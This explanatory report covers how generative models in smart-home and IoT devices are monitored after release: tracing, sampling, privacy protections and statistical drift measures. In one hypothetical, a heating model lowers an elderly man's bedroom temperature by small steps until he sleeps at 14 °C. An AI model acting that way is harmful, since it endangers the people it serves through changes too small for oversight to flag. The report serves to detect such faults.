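# Monitoring generative AI in connected devices after release: drift, anomalies and emerging harms

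## Generative models in connected devices and what changes after release

An Internet of Things (IoT) system is a set of networked devices that sense or act on the physical world, plus the software that connects them. The devices include home thermostats, doorbell cameras, factory vibration sensors and glucose monitors. They automatically send readings and status data (telemetry), and many contain an actuator, which is a part that acts on the world, such as a lock, valve, motor or heater switch. *Large Language Models in the IoT Ecosystem* (Khatiwada, Hopper and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of connected devices in 2023 at more than 16 billion.

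For a long time, fixed rules or small single-purpose models determined how a connected device responded to a sensor reading. Manufacturers now add generative models, which produce text, images, code or commands. The most common kind is the large language model (LLM), which takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It can describe camera footage, answer a question about sensor readings or send a command to a device. Laboratory tests give only a rough idea of how a model will behave in thousands of different buildings, so the companies that run it have to keep measuring its behavior once people depend on it, which is called post-deployment monitoring.

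Most of the products on sale are for the home. Google launched its assistant Gemini for Home in early access in October 2025 and had brought it to 19 countries by the time Engadget published *Google updates Gemini for Home with AI-powered camera automations*. Google will retire the older Google Assistant from home devices in August 2027 (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini for Home gets faster responses, smoother chats*). Amazon now gives all Prime members its upgraded assistant, Alexa+, at no extra charge (Hively, 2026, *Amazon Prime comes with an Alexa upgrade you should know about*).

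There is less evidence from industry and health. The 30 papers that Khatiwada and colleagues surveyed include a system that tracks patients' treatment schedules through sensors and sends medication reminders, and ideas for models that would warn a diabetic patient about glucose readings or interpret factory technicians' logs. Most of these are prototypes or proposals. CottonBot, a more concrete case from farming, is an assistant that uses field sensors and weather data to advise cotton growers on irrigation. Sevinç, Türkoğlu and Kök (2026) list it in *Agentic IoT* among about two dozen studies, many of which predate LLMs.

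### One event in one home

Consider an invented fleet of 100,000 homes, each making 200 model calls a day. This example fleet produces 20 million model outputs a day.

At 18:40 on a winter evening, the living-room sensor in one home reports 17.2. The hub, a small computer that connects the devices in the house, adds the unit, the room, the time and the name of that room's thermostat. A resident says, "It's chilly in here."

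What happens next depends on the software. Home Assistant, an open-source home-control system, is a useful guide because its developers publish how it works. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes a non-AI matcher that handles commands first. By default, "Turn on the kitchen light" never reaches an LLM, but a remark about the kitchen being dark does, as would the remark about the cold. The model then receives the request, instructions, and a list of tools (functions it may call). It outputs a tool call with arguments, here "set temperature, living room, 21." According to Home Assistant's developer documentation, the software then checks the arguments against the format the tool expects, runs the call, and returns a result or an error to the model. The sample code allows up to ten rounds of this before the final answer.

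The resident hears that the heating is now at 21 degrees. The thermostat switches on, the radiator warms, and at 19:20 the sensor reports 20.1, which becomes part of the context for the next call. The command has changed the model's later input by warming the room, a physical effect that a chat window does not have. A trace is the linked record of the whole event, from sensor reading through model output to command and resulting device state.

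For a camera, the model's context is an image. *Gemini for Home* (Akella, 2025) describes how Google's cameras split the work between the device and the cloud. A small model on the device selects key frames and metadata, and the cloud uses them, with the video, to write a description. Instead of a generic animal alert, the resident reads "dog barking and digging in garden", an example from Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features*. A description can also trigger physical actions, as Engadget reports that residents can now have whatever a camera shows start a household routine.

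Home Assistant's own demonstration is humbler and, for anyone designing a monitor, more awkward. Every five minutes a hub sends a snapshot of a chicken coop to a model, which must answer with a number, and the hub stores that number as a sensor called "Chickens". Anyone who later looks at the hub's list of sensors will find a model's estimate sitting beside real thermometer readings in the same format. (The coop alone makes 288 calls a day, so 200 per home is not an extravagant assumption.)

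Sevinç and colleagues propose three tiers for such systems. Devices do narrow tasks in milliseconds; a hub or nearby server coordinates several devices over seconds; the cloud holds the largest models and the long-term memory, and may take minutes or hours to plan. Readings travel up the tiers and commands travel down. The hub turns raw device messages into context that a model can use, and turns the model's plans into commands that each device can carry out. The proposal doesn't describe any product, but its division fits the home above, with the sensor and thermostat on the device tier, the matcher and tool calls on the hub, and the LLM in the cloud.

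The LLM could also run on hardware in the home. *Generative Artificial Intelligence for Internet of Things Computing* (Mangione, Savaglio and Fortino, 2025), a review of 74 studies, describes the trade-off. Cloud services offer computing power but add delay and reduce privacy. Local hardware responds faster and keeps data at home, but it runs smaller models, and keeping them up to date across many kinds of device is hard. Home Assistant supports both arrangements and limits a local model to the devices the user has exposed to it. The choice strongly affects monitoring, because a cloud operator can count every call, but if the model runs locally and nothing leaves the house, the operator sees nothing unless the household agrees to send records.

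### What changes after release

After release, the sensors, the world they measure, the people who use the product, the model, and the software connecting them can all change, even though the product keeps its name.

Suppose someone moves the living-room sensor to a shelf above the radiator. Its readings rise by three degrees, but the room is no warmer. This is input shift, a change in the distribution of what the model receives. Detecting it requires a baseline, meaning data or behaviour from a period judged normal. A real change in the world, such as the first cold week of the year, also produces input shift, even though nothing is broken.

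Now suppose the sensor stays in place but a baby arrives. When two adults who like to sleep in the cold used the bedroom, the right response to a reading of 16 °C was to do nothing. With a baby in the room, the right response to the same reading is to turn on the heat. This is concept drift, a change in the right output for the same input. It is the harder of the two problems for a monitor to detect, because the readings may look exactly as they did last month.

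User behavior also changes, sometimes because the product has changed. According to Google's release notes, in April 2026 Gemini for Home began keeping the microphone open for a few seconds after each answer for users who turned the feature on. They could then skip the wake phrase and speak in fragments that make sense only after the previous sentence. That same month, Google expanded the service to 16 more countries and seven more languages. Both changes alter the speech the model receives across a fleet of devices, even if no sensor has moved.

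Model change includes any change to the weights, settings, instructions or serving software that produce the output. In May 2026, Google moved homes in its early-access programme to Gemini 3.1, so a household that kept using the same phrases was now talking to a different model. Smaller adjustments also count, such as a December 2025 update that changed how well the camera system distinguished dogs from cats at a distance (9to5Google, 2025).

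How much control a company has over changes after release depends on how it built its product. *A Survey of Foundation Models for IoT* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes systems that only send instructions to a ready-made model, systems that add memory, tools and planning, and systems whose builders train the weights on device data. A thermostat maker that rents another firm's model may find that its product behaves differently even though it hasn't changed its own code.

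The software that connects the parts can also change, which is easy to forget. In March 2026 Google changed how its assistant groups devices. The assistant now uses the manufacturer's metadata to recognize a lamp named "Table Glow" as a light, so "turn on the lights" switches on a lamp that it used to skip. "Turn off the kitchen" now affects only lights. A resident would call this a change in the assistant, but Google's notes do not make clear whether it altered the model, the device list or the code that joins them.

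Some software changes distort the measurements used for monitoring. In November 2025, Google's cameras stopped producing descriptions for events that showed only generic motion (9to5Google, 2025). Anyone using the number of descriptions per home as a sign of activity would have seen a drop on the day of the update, even in homes where activity hadn't changed. The same batch of fixes corrected smart displays that showed temperatures in the wrong unit, an error that could have appeared even if the model's output was correct.

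An anomaly is a single event or short run of events that departs from the baseline. For example, a kitchen sensor might report 60 °C for two minutes at night, or a model might send forty thermostat commands in an hour when it usually sends three. The cause may be a fault, a fire or a child playing with the voice assistant.

An emergent harm is one that tests before release did not show and that arises from long use, many users or interactions between devices. For example, a model that controls heating might lower the temperature of an elderly man's bedroom by half a degree whenever a week passes without complaint. By February he could be sleeping at 14 °C. Because each command was small and within the permitted range, no single event in the record would look like an anomaly.

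### Why tests before release miss them

Testing before release can't cover every combination of devices and homes, such as an old thermostat, an oddly named lamp and a thick wall. Akella counted more than 800 million devices from many makers on Google's platform when Gemini for Home launched. Wei and colleagues note that IoT data vary so much that conventional models trained in one setting often fail in another. Large pretrained models should cope better because they have seen more kinds of data, but their training rarely includes sensor readings. Akella's announcement asked device makers to begin testing their existing connections immediately, in the same month that Google began the rollout to users. Some combinations may therefore have had their first serious test within days of their first real use.

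Generative models add another difficulty because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. Suppose a request fails once in 1,000 runs. A tester who tries it 20 times has about a 2% chance of seeing the failure. If each of the 100,000 homes in the example fleet makes that request once a day, it fails in about 100 homes daily. The same problem arises at any failure rate low enough for testing to miss and high enough to matter across the fleet.

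Updates also matter after release, because a test result applies only to the version tested. Google promises features and fixes "every couple weeks" in its release notes, but they come more often, with nine dates listed in the eleven weeks between 17 February and 5 May 2026. (Google says that Gemini helps write these notes and that they may need correcting.) Faults in handling ordinary requests can also last or return. Keverenge reports that in late November 2026, more than a year after launch, Google fixed a bug in which the assistant sometimes lost track of the conversation, so that a request to turn the living-room lights back on could fail shortly after a request to turn them off.

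Testing before release is still useful because it catches common failures that show up in a typical house. But a company that tests only before release is relying on results from homes unlike its customers', and often from a different model than the one they have.

### NIST's definition and six categories

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest public attempt to organize this work. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published it in March as NIST AI 800-4. It defines post-deployment as the period after a system enters "at least partial working operation", and monitoring as any type of measurement in that period, continuous or not, including tracking, evaluation and data collection. The definition covers the AI system and the components that interact with it directly, but excludes broader matters such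 as economic trends. In the example home, it would reasonably cover the sensor, hub, model and thermostat. A pilot with 50 families counts as deployment, so monitoring should start with the pilot rather than the national launch.

Rao and colleagues drafted a set of categories from 23 papers, with some help from three LLMs that sorted the abstracts. They then held three online workshops in April and May 2025, one each for 33 federal staff, 26 outside specialists and 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These figures add up to 216, but Rao and colleagues also report a total of over 250.) Suggestions from attendees and the papers' own references brought the reading list to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop remarks by theme and revised the categories based on attendees' comments.

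The table lists the six categories and the question Rao and colleagues attach to each. The right-hand column applies them to the home with the cold living room.

| Category | NIST's question | A measurement in the example home |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Share of remarks about the cold that lead to the right thermostat changing |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Seconds from request to heating, and calls lost when the internet connection drops |
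| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | How often residents reverse a command within five minutes |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Unlock commands that follow a voice from outside the window |
| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Whether the provider deletes camera clips by the date the rules require |
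| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Total heating load when the model warms many homes at once |

The effect in the last row is visible only across the whole fleet. If 100,000 homes each have a 2-kilowatt electric heater and the model switches them all on at six o'clock, the fleet draws 200 megawatts, but no household sees anything odd.

This evidence offers terms for discussing monitoring more than a method for doing it. Rao and colleagues collected what practitioners and researchers said about monitoring, but did not test any technique or measure how many failures one would catch. They mainly list obstacles, including missing standards, disagreement about what to measure, cost and hiring. Their work is not specific to connected devices, but it does list telemetry as an underused source of information on how people use AI systems. That seems right for homes,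 and perhaps understated, because a thermometer can at least show whether a room got warmer, while a chat service often has no independent check on whether its answer was true.

The categories also overlap, as the authors acknowledge, and they group measurements by the question each one answers, not by the cause of a problem. Suppose a hub update starts passing temperatures in Fahrenheit without the unit. The model receives 63 where it used to receive 17 and turns the heating off. Functionality figures worsen and residents start reversing commands, so the problem shows up in two categories, but the operational figures look normal because every message arrived on time. To find the cause, someone has to compare the number that left the sensor with the number that reached the model.

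## Recording what devices, model and commands did

An engineer can compare the number that left a sensor with the number that reached the model only if the company kept both. The table sets out a trace that would be enough to investigate most faults in the home with the cold living room. (The version numbers and exact seconds are invented, like the home.)

| Field | In the example home | What an engineer can't tell without it |
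|---|---|---|
| Device and firmware version | Living-room sensor, firmware 2.3 | Whether bad readings come from one product or one update |
| Raw reading, with unit and time | 17.2 °C at 18:39:50 | Whether the sensor or the hub produced a wrong number |
| Context given to the model | The resident's remark, the room, the reading, the thermostat's name | Whether the model had the right facts |
| Model and instruction version | Exact model name, instruction set 41 | Whether behavior changed because someone changed the model or its instructions |
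| Output | Tool call and spoken reply | Whether a wrong command began with the model or with the hub |
| Command | Set living room to 21, accepted | Whether the hub altered, refused or repeated the request |
| Device state afterwards | Target 21, heating on at 18:40:06; 20.1 °C at 19:20 | Whether anything happened in the room |

Suppose the resident complains the next morning that the room never got warm. The device state shows that the thermostat's target stayed at 18, and the cause is a flat battery. The failure isn't visible in the model's output, which gave the heating as 21, or in the command record, which shows that the hub accepted the command.

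Now suppose the heating did come on, but in the bedroom. If the context listed the bedroom thermostat as the living-room one, the fault is in the device list; otherwise, it is in the model. An engineer without the context might spend a week rewriting the instructions for a model that had responded correctly to bad input.

*AgentTether* (2026) is a system for diagnosing failures in LLM agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, using tools. It similarly divides each step into what the model observed, the reasoning it gave, the action, and the feedback. It temporarily replaces the functions that call the model with versions that also save the full request and response, so developers don't have to change the agent's own code.

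*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares logging methods on ten criteria. One criterion, whether the log includes the permission behind an action, is worth adding to the table for locks, because an unlock command that is ordinary from a resident is alarming from a voice on the street. Wang and colleagues wrote the criteria for software agents, and none of them covers firmware or physical results. They also warn that a detailed log may still lack the evidence an investigator needs. A trace with pages of context but no record of the thermostat's state would have this problem.

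### Joining the records

The sensor, the hub and the cloud each keep their own records. To link them, the hub can create a trace number when the resident speaks and attach it to every message that follows. The W3C Trace Context web standard sets the format for passing such a number between programs. According to Anthropic's documentation, if a developer's application already has a trace open, the Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, picks up that trace's number. Model calls and tool runs then appear inside that trace instead of in a separate one.

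The trace number may not reach the devices. A cheap thermostat may have no place for it in its messages, so the company has to match "heating on" to the right command by device name and time. The sensor's reading of 17.2 has no trace number either, because it was taken before anyone spoke. Linking both the reading and the thermostat's action to the command therefore depends on accurate clocks.

Clocks in connected devices are often inaccurate. In *A System for Clock Synchronization in an Internet of Things* (2018), Mani, Durairajan and colleagues tested four Arduino boards and a Raspberry Pi, small computers popular for prototypes. The Arduinos were off by 700 to 1,600 milliseconds, and in tests at different temperatures clocks drifted by up to 600 milliseconds over short periods. IoT cloud services can make this worse by sending devices the time without allowing for how long the message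 takes to arrive. Some protocols measure the delay but assume it is the same in both directions. In one of the paper's examples, a message takes 400 milliseconds to go out and 200 to come back, so a clock that is 20 milliseconds behind appears to be 120 behind. The researchers' protocol kept clocks accurate to about 15 milliseconds.

A timestamp error of one second hardly matters for a radiator, but if a door receives "lock" and "unlock" within the same second, the record may show them in the wrong order.

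Larger errors come from devices that have no real clock. *SENSE* (2019), a proposal for collecting readings from many sensors, notes that many microcontrollers only count the time since they last started. After a power cut, the count restarts from zero. If the hub then misjudges the thermostat's time by 90 seconds, the record can place "heating on" before the resident spoke, and an engineer may conclude that somebody turned the dial by hand.

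*SENSE* also points to a remedy, because even cheap clocks measure short spans well. The sensor can report "17.2, measured 40 seconds ago", and the hub can use its own clock to work out when the reading was taken. The error grows with the age of the reading. A clock that is off by 100 parts per million drifts by a few thousandths of a second in 40 seconds, but by 26 seconds over three days offline.

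Some records never reach the operator. OpenTelemetry's *When Missing Telemetry Is the Signal* (2026), from an open-source project that sets common formats for telemetry, warns that an empty dashboard can mean either that nothing happened or that reporting stopped. One transfer can silently drop events while every service is still running. By default, Anthropic's toolkit discards telemetry it can't deliver, and the agent carries on without the application seeing an error. The toolkit sends traces every five seconds, so a sudden crash can also erase the record of the moments before it. If the hub numbers its traces in sequence, the cloud operator can see when some are missing, such as 813 and 814. A regular "still here" message from the hub lets the operator check that a home with no activity is still connected.

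Some records arrive late. A hub that loses its connection at 18:30 may upload the evening's traces the next morning. The company needs to store the time of each event, so that a cold evening doesn't look like a cold morning, and the time its record arrived, so that people can see why a day's totals changed after they read them. It also needs a waiting period before it treats a day's figures as final. Some traces will still be missing after that, and homes with bad connections will lose more of them. Those homes probably also have more failed commands, so a failure rate based on the traces that arrived is likely to be too low.

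### How much data the fleet produces

A 4-kilobyte trace holds about 4,000 characters of plain text. At that size, the example fleet's 20 million calls produce 80 gigabytes a day, or 2.4 terabytes in 30 days. If every call also carries a 200-kilobyte image, the images add 4 terabytes a day, or 120 terabytes in 30 days. If only one call in twenty has an image, which is more likely, the daily total for traces and images is 280 gigabytes.

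The 4-kilobyte figure assumes that the company doesn't store the model's instructions and tool descriptions with each call. These can be longer than everything else in the trace and are often identical across thousands of homes, so the company can store each version once and record the version number in each trace.

A single home's 200 calls a day take up 800 kilobytes as text, or about 40 megabytes if they all include images. A month of calls with images takes up 1.2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory card. The hub could therefore keep every trace for a month while the cloud keeps a sample.

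### Which traces to keep

Uniform sampling gives every trace the same chance of selection. If each call is one trace, a 1% sample of the fleet's traces contains 200,000 a day, which is far more than people could read but takes up only 800 megabytes. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the share of calls that fail, but not of the share of homes with a problem, because a home that makes 1,000 calls a day counts five times as much as one that makes 200.

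Uniform sampling can also miss rare failures. If a request fails in 100 homes a day, a 1% sample contains one of those failures on average, and none on 37% of days.

The decision to keep or discard must also cover the whole trace. If the device, hub and cloud each kept a random 1% of their own records, all three parts would survive for only one event in a million. Programs can avoid this by calculating the decision from the trace number, which gives them all the same answer.

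The company could instead keep everything from a sample of 1,000 homes. That is much better for detecting slow changes, such as a bedroom that gets half a degree cooler every week. But if a fault affects a thermostat found in only 50 homes, there is a 60% chance that none of those homes is in the sample.

Stratified sampling divides the traces into groups, such as device type or language, and takes a chosen number from each. Suppose 20,000 of the fleet's daily calls are lock commands, of which 2% are wrong, and the error rate for all other calls is 0.1%. If the company takes 10,000 traces from each group, it finds about 210 errors, an error rate of 1.05%, which is about ten times the true figure of 0.10%. Analysts must therefore weight each group's error rate by its share of all calls, so the company needs a count of every call even if it discards most traces. Stratifying also helps only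 with groups that somebody thought to define. If the model misunderstands a regional accent and nobody records accents, the company can't take extra traces from the homes where people speak with it.

With event-triggered sampling, the company keeps a trace when something notable happens, such as an error, an unlocked door or a resident reversing a command within five minutes. This method collects more failures per gigabyte than other sampling methods, but it is also the most biased. It over-represents people who notice a problem and act on it, so an elderly man who never touches his thermostat may never appear. It can also mislead analysts about causes. If 80% of the triggered traces come from the evening, that may only be because people are home then, so analysts need a random sample for comparison.

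A sensible plan for the example fleet is to count everything, keep a random 1% of traces, and keep extra traces for locks, rare devices and events that set off a trigger. Each stored trace should include the reason it was kept and its probability of selection, or nobody will be able to calculate a fleet-wide rate later.

### What current tools record

OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* is the nearest thing to a common standard. A span is the record of one timed step, such as a model call or a tool run, and linked spans make up a trace. The conventions give each field a fixed name so that different tools can read the same record. The record of every model call must have two fields, the type of operation and the provider. Recommended fields include token counts (tokens are the pieces of text a model reads and writes), the name of the model that answered, and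 the model's randomness setting, called "temperature", which could be mistaken for a heating device's temperature reading. A separate field holds the name of the model the developer requested, which may be less exact than the name of the model that answered.

By default, OpenTelemetry leaves out instructions, context, outputs, tool arguments and tool results because they are often large and sensitive, but developers can choose to record them. In the example home, a default record would show that a tool called "set temperature" ran, but not that the model chose 21. The tables for model calls and tool runs also have no fields for firmware or sensor readings, so developers have to add their own. For products in use where volume or privacy is a concern, OpenTelemetry recommends storing the content separately, under its own access rules, and putting a reference to it on the span. It has not yet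 standardized how to write that reference.

OpenTelemetry's conventions also affect sampling. They list the fields that should be available when a span starts, so that software can decide whether to keep it. These include the operation and the requested model, but whether a command succeeded is not yet known. If a trigger depends on the result, the hub must hold the trace until the event ends, which could take 40 minutes for a radiator. Under the conventions, a function that a developer has installed to upload content should run regardless of the sampling decision. A team that keeps 1% of its spans to save storage could therefore still upload the content of all 20 million calls.

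These conventions are unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by 21 August. Older software should keep using the older field names unless its users choose otherwise, so older and newer hubs may send the same fact under different names. Some toolkits have used their own field names. According to a post on Vercel's forum, *OpenTelemetry Gen AI Semantic Conventions Support*, the tracing tools Phoenix and Langfuse couldn't extract prompts and answers from Vercel's AI toolkit without custom adapters. Shared names would not solve every problem, because records with the same structure can still differ in meaning, as Wang and colleagues point out. "Temperature: 21" might be the target on one thermostat and the measured value on another.

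Cloud monitoring services can display these records, but ordinary application monitoring reveals little about a model. *Monitor Every GenAI Token with Grafana and Azure Monitor* (Bertram, 2026) describes a support agent whose bill jumps while every call returns "200 OK", the web's code for success. The monitoring data doesn't identify the model, tokens or tool involved. Bertram's solution is to send generative AI spans to Microsoft's Application Insights and chart token use, delays and errors. Model providers have also begun to supply such data themselves. Anthropic launched trace export from its Claude Platform as a public beta in October 2026, according to *Claude Platform Now Sends Agent Traces Straight to Your Observability Stack* (Smith, 2026).

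IoT platforms store the other half of the trace. Amazon's AWS IoT can keep a "device shadow" and Microsoft's Azure IoT Hub a "device twin". Each is a stored document that records the state software requested and the state the device last reported. These documents cover the last two rows of the table reasonably well, but they don't show why the software requested 21 degrees unless the developer also stores the trace number. Connecting the two halves takes custom work, and OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) describes adding records to even one new AI framework as a substantial engineering job. OpenTelemetry is testing whether AI agents can do much of that job, with engineers reviewing the plan and the code.

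There is little evidence on how well any of these tools help people find faults. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and found none that covered a whole production system. Of the 78 that presented an approach or tool, 45 had no formal evaluation and nine included a test in live production. For generative AI, most of the evidence came from outside academic publishing, including vendors' own claims. A company can learn what a tool records from its documentation, but will have to check for itself whether those records are enough to find faults.

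### Privacy in the home

A time-ordered list of heating and lighting commands shows when a family wakes up, goes out and goes to bed. Removing the family's name offers limited protection. Rao and colleagues cite a warning that timestamps and details of an AI agent's activity can help an outsider identify its user.

Private data also gets into records by accident. *Where Sensitive Data Hides in OpenTelemetry® Pipelines, and How to Find It* (Kröhling, 2026) describes a bank whose staff started a program with a password in its launch command. Monitoring software copied the whole command onto every span and sent it to an outside vendor. In a home, the same could happen with a camera address that contains an access code, or a device named "Emma's insulin fridge".

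The strongest protection is to process traces on the hub and send out only the results. This works well for faults that engineers can anticipate. For example, a hub can check whether the sensor reading matches the number in the model's context and report only "match" or "no match". It works badly when a camera mistakes a resident for a stranger, because judging the description requires the image and perhaps a better model than the hub can run. The company also can't use data it never received to answer new questions later.

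Redaction removes or replaces private details. Honeycomb's *OpenTelemetry Collector Configuration for LLM Observability* (2026) places this step in the collector, a program that receives and forwards telemetry. If the collector runs in the company's cloud, private data leaves the house before it is redacted, so a cautious company would run one on the hub. *Deployment and Monitoring of AI systems*, a teaching text on secure AI, suggests scanning a model's outputs with text patterns or software that recognizes names. But a filter on the output won't find an access code in a device's address. Redaction can also remove the evidence of a fault. If the model confuses "Emma's room" with "Emma's old room", a trace with "[room]" in both places won't show the mistake. Replacing the names with "room 7" and "room 8" shows that the model chose the wrong room but hides the similarity that probably caused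 the mistake.

Aggregation keeps totals, such as the share of commands that residents reverse under each firmware version. Totals can show that a fault began on Tuesday with version 2.3, but they can't show what the model received. A total for just three homes also reveals a lot about each of them. But if the company hides any group smaller than 50 homes, a fault in a thermostat used in only 40 homes won't appear in the breakdown. Rao and colleagues quote the phrase "privacy vs. granularity trade-off" for this conflict.

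Differential privacy puts a number on the protection. The company adds random noise to a total so that the presence of any one home makes little difference to what it publishes. Formally, if D and D′ are two sets of records that differ by one home, then for any set of results S:

Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

Here M is the procedure that produces the noisy total, and a smaller ε means stronger privacy. A common method draws the noise from a Laplace distribution. The typical size of the noise (its standard deviation) is then about 1.4 times the most that one home can add to the total, divided by ε.

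Suppose an update causes 100 more homes than usual to reverse a command. If each home adds at most one to the count and ε is 1, the noise is about 1.4 and the increase is obvious. If the company counts calls instead, a single home can add as many as 200, which raises the noise to about 283 and hides an increase of 100. Repeated reports also weaken the protection. By the simplest accounting rule, 30 daily counts at ε = 1 give a total of ε = 30, which guarantees almost no privacy. Keeping the monthly total at ε = 1 raises the noise in the daily count of homes to about 42, so an increase of 100 is still visible but one of 20 is not. Differential privacy is therefore useful for noticing faults across the fleet, but it can't supply the individual trace needed to explain a fault.

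The best compromise for the example fleet is probably to keep full traces on the hub for a month and send noisy counts to the cloud. When a count jumps, the company can ask the affected households for the traces around the event. It can't recover traces from a hub that has died, and the households that agree may not be typical. Consent also has to cover everyone who needs to see the record. Rao and colleagues note that activity logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without permission. A thermostat maker that rents its model could have a trace that proves the model was at fault but be unable to show it to the firm that could fix the model.

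## Measuring change in the incoming device data

Once a hub has stored a month of traces, the company can measure how much new inputs differ from old ones. The calculation compares two batches of the same kind of data, such as living-room temperatures from a week in October and a week in November, and expresses the difference as a number. It doesn't require knowing what the model should have done with the readings, so a hub can run it on every sensor every night.

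Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, write P(X) for the distribution of inputs and P(Y|X) for the distribution of right outputs given an input. Input shift changes P(X), while concept drift changes P(Y|X). Comparing inputs uses only X, so it can miss concept drift, such as the drift caused by the baby's arrival in the cold bedroom.

### Single readings

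For any temperature x, let F(x) be the share of baseline readings at or below x, and G(x) the same share in the new batch. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two:

D = max |F(x) − G(x)|

It is 0 for identical batches and 1 for batches that don't overlap.

Wasserstein distance is easiest to picture with two batches of equal size. Sort each batch from coldest to warmest, then pair the coldest reading in one with the coldest in the other, and so on upward. The distance is the average difference within the pairs, in degrees. Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026), in *Severe but Harmless*, give the form for batches of any size, in which F⁻¹(u) is the temperature with a share u of the readings below it:

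W = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − G⁻¹(u)| du

Banks use the population stability index (PSI) to check whether loan applicants still resemble the people on whom they built a scoring model. It divides the data into bins. If p is a bin's share of the baseline and q its share of the new batch, then:

PSI = sum over bins of (q − p) ln(q/p)

Suppose a living room's readings are normally spread evenly between 17 and 21 °C, and PSI uses four bins: below 18, 18 to 19, 19 to 20, and 20 or above. The table shows how the measures respond to three faults.

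| Fault | KS | Wasserstein | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every reading is 3 °C too high | 0.75 | 3.0 °C | Infinite |
| The sensor is stuck at 19 °C | 0.50 | 1.0 °C | Infinite |
| One reading in 100 becomes 60 °C | 0.01 | 0.41 °C | 0.0003 |

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic reaches its maximum of 1 once the two batches of readings stop overlapping, so it would be 1 for an error of either 4 °C or 40 °C. Wasserstein distance keeps growing with the error, and an engineer can read it in degrees. The population stability index (PSI) depends on where the bin edges are. If a reading of 60 °C falls into the same bin as one of 20.5 °C, it barely affects the index.

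The infinite values arise because the new batch leaves some bins empty. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) describes this problem, which also occurs when a category appears for the first time, such as a new device type. For data with small categories, Ba (2026), in *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems*, recommends the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each of the two batches with their average. It stays finite when bins are empty and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69. According to *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025), this ceiling makes it less sensitive to shifts.

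PSI can also be too low to attract attention. Suppose 60% of a fleet's voice requests concern lighting, 30% heating and 10% locks, and a month later the shares are 50%, 30% and 20%:

(0.5 − 0.6) ln(0.5/0.6) + (0.3 − 0.3) ln(0.3/0.3) + (0.2 − 0.1) ln(0.2/0.1) = 0.018 + 0 + 0.069 ≈ 0.09

By custom, a PSI under 0.1 means no substantial change, yet the share of lock requests has doubled. Ba recommends reporting each bin's contribution. Here locks account for about four-fifths of the total, which would be hard to miss in a list. (The Jensen-Shannon divergence for the same change is only 0.011, so a company that switches measures must also change its threshold.)

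The customary thresholds are only conventions. *A critical review* puts the line for a substantial change at 0.25, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, puts it at 0.2. Ba points out that neither the 0.1 nor the 0.25 threshold has a statistical basis, and builds on a rule that Yurdakul and Naranjo published in 2021. If two large batches of n and m independent readings come from the same distribution, then

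nm/(n + m) × PSI

approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of bins. With three bins, a result above 5.99 should occur by chance only 5% of the time. For the voice requests above, batches of 100 give 4.4, which could easily be chance, and batches of 1,000 give 44, which could not.

In the example fleet, with 20 million calls in each batch, even a PSI of less than one millionth would be statistically significant, so significance is nearly useless at that scale. In a single home, batches are so small that the customary threshold is far too sensitive. With ten bins and 100 readings in each batch, PSI averages 0.18 when nothing has changed, and it exceeds 0.1 about 83% of the time.

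The chi-squared rule also assumes independent readings. A thermometer that reports every minute produces 1,440 readings a day, but each is almost the same as the one before, so the rule would raise too many alarms. It is safer to calculate PSI between pairs of ordinary weeks and see how large it usually gets. (Thresholds that have to work for months across a whole fleet raise further problems.)

All these measures examine one kind of reading at a time, so they can miss a change in how readings move together. If an installer swaps the names of two bedroom sensors with similar temperatures, each distribution looks normal, but the reading called "north bedroom" no longer rises when the north radiator comes on. *Runtime Uncertainty Monitoring for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems Using Bayesian Networks* (2026) uses PSI and a measure of correlation shift, which calculates the correlations between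 all numeric variables in each of two batches and then the distance between the two sets.

### Text and images

Sentences and photographs have no natural order, as temperature readings do, so a neural network first has to turn each one into an embedding, a list of numbers in which similar items get similar values. "It's chilly in here" and "I'm freezing" should have embeddings close together, with "unlock the front door" further away.

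Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares two batches of embeddings. It needs a similarity function k that is close to 1 for neighboring embeddings and close to 0 for distant ones:

MMD² = average k(old, old) + average k(new, new) − 2 × average k(old, new)

If nothing has changed, an old image is as similar to a new image as to another old one, and the terms in the MMD formula cancel out. If a camera's lens fogs up, the new images resemble each other more than they resemble the old ones, and MMD rises.

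The raw value means little by itself. To give it a scale, Guan and Zhou (2026), in *Detecting Performance Degradation under Data Shift in Pathology Vision-Language Model*, drew 20 batches of 5,000 images from their reference data and measured how far each batch was from the full set. They divided later scores by the average of these distances, so a score of 25 meant 25 times the ordinary variation.

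Another method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. Engineers label the old images 0 and the new ones 1, train a simple model on some of them, and test it on the rest. The usual score is the chance that the classifier rates a random new image as more likely to be new than a random old one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. Engineers can then look at the images that the classifier most confidently labels as new, where they might find snow or a cobweb. But the classifier needs only one difference to separate the two sets, so if a doorbell maker redesigns the logo in the corner of its pictures, the score could approach 1 even though nothing important has changed.

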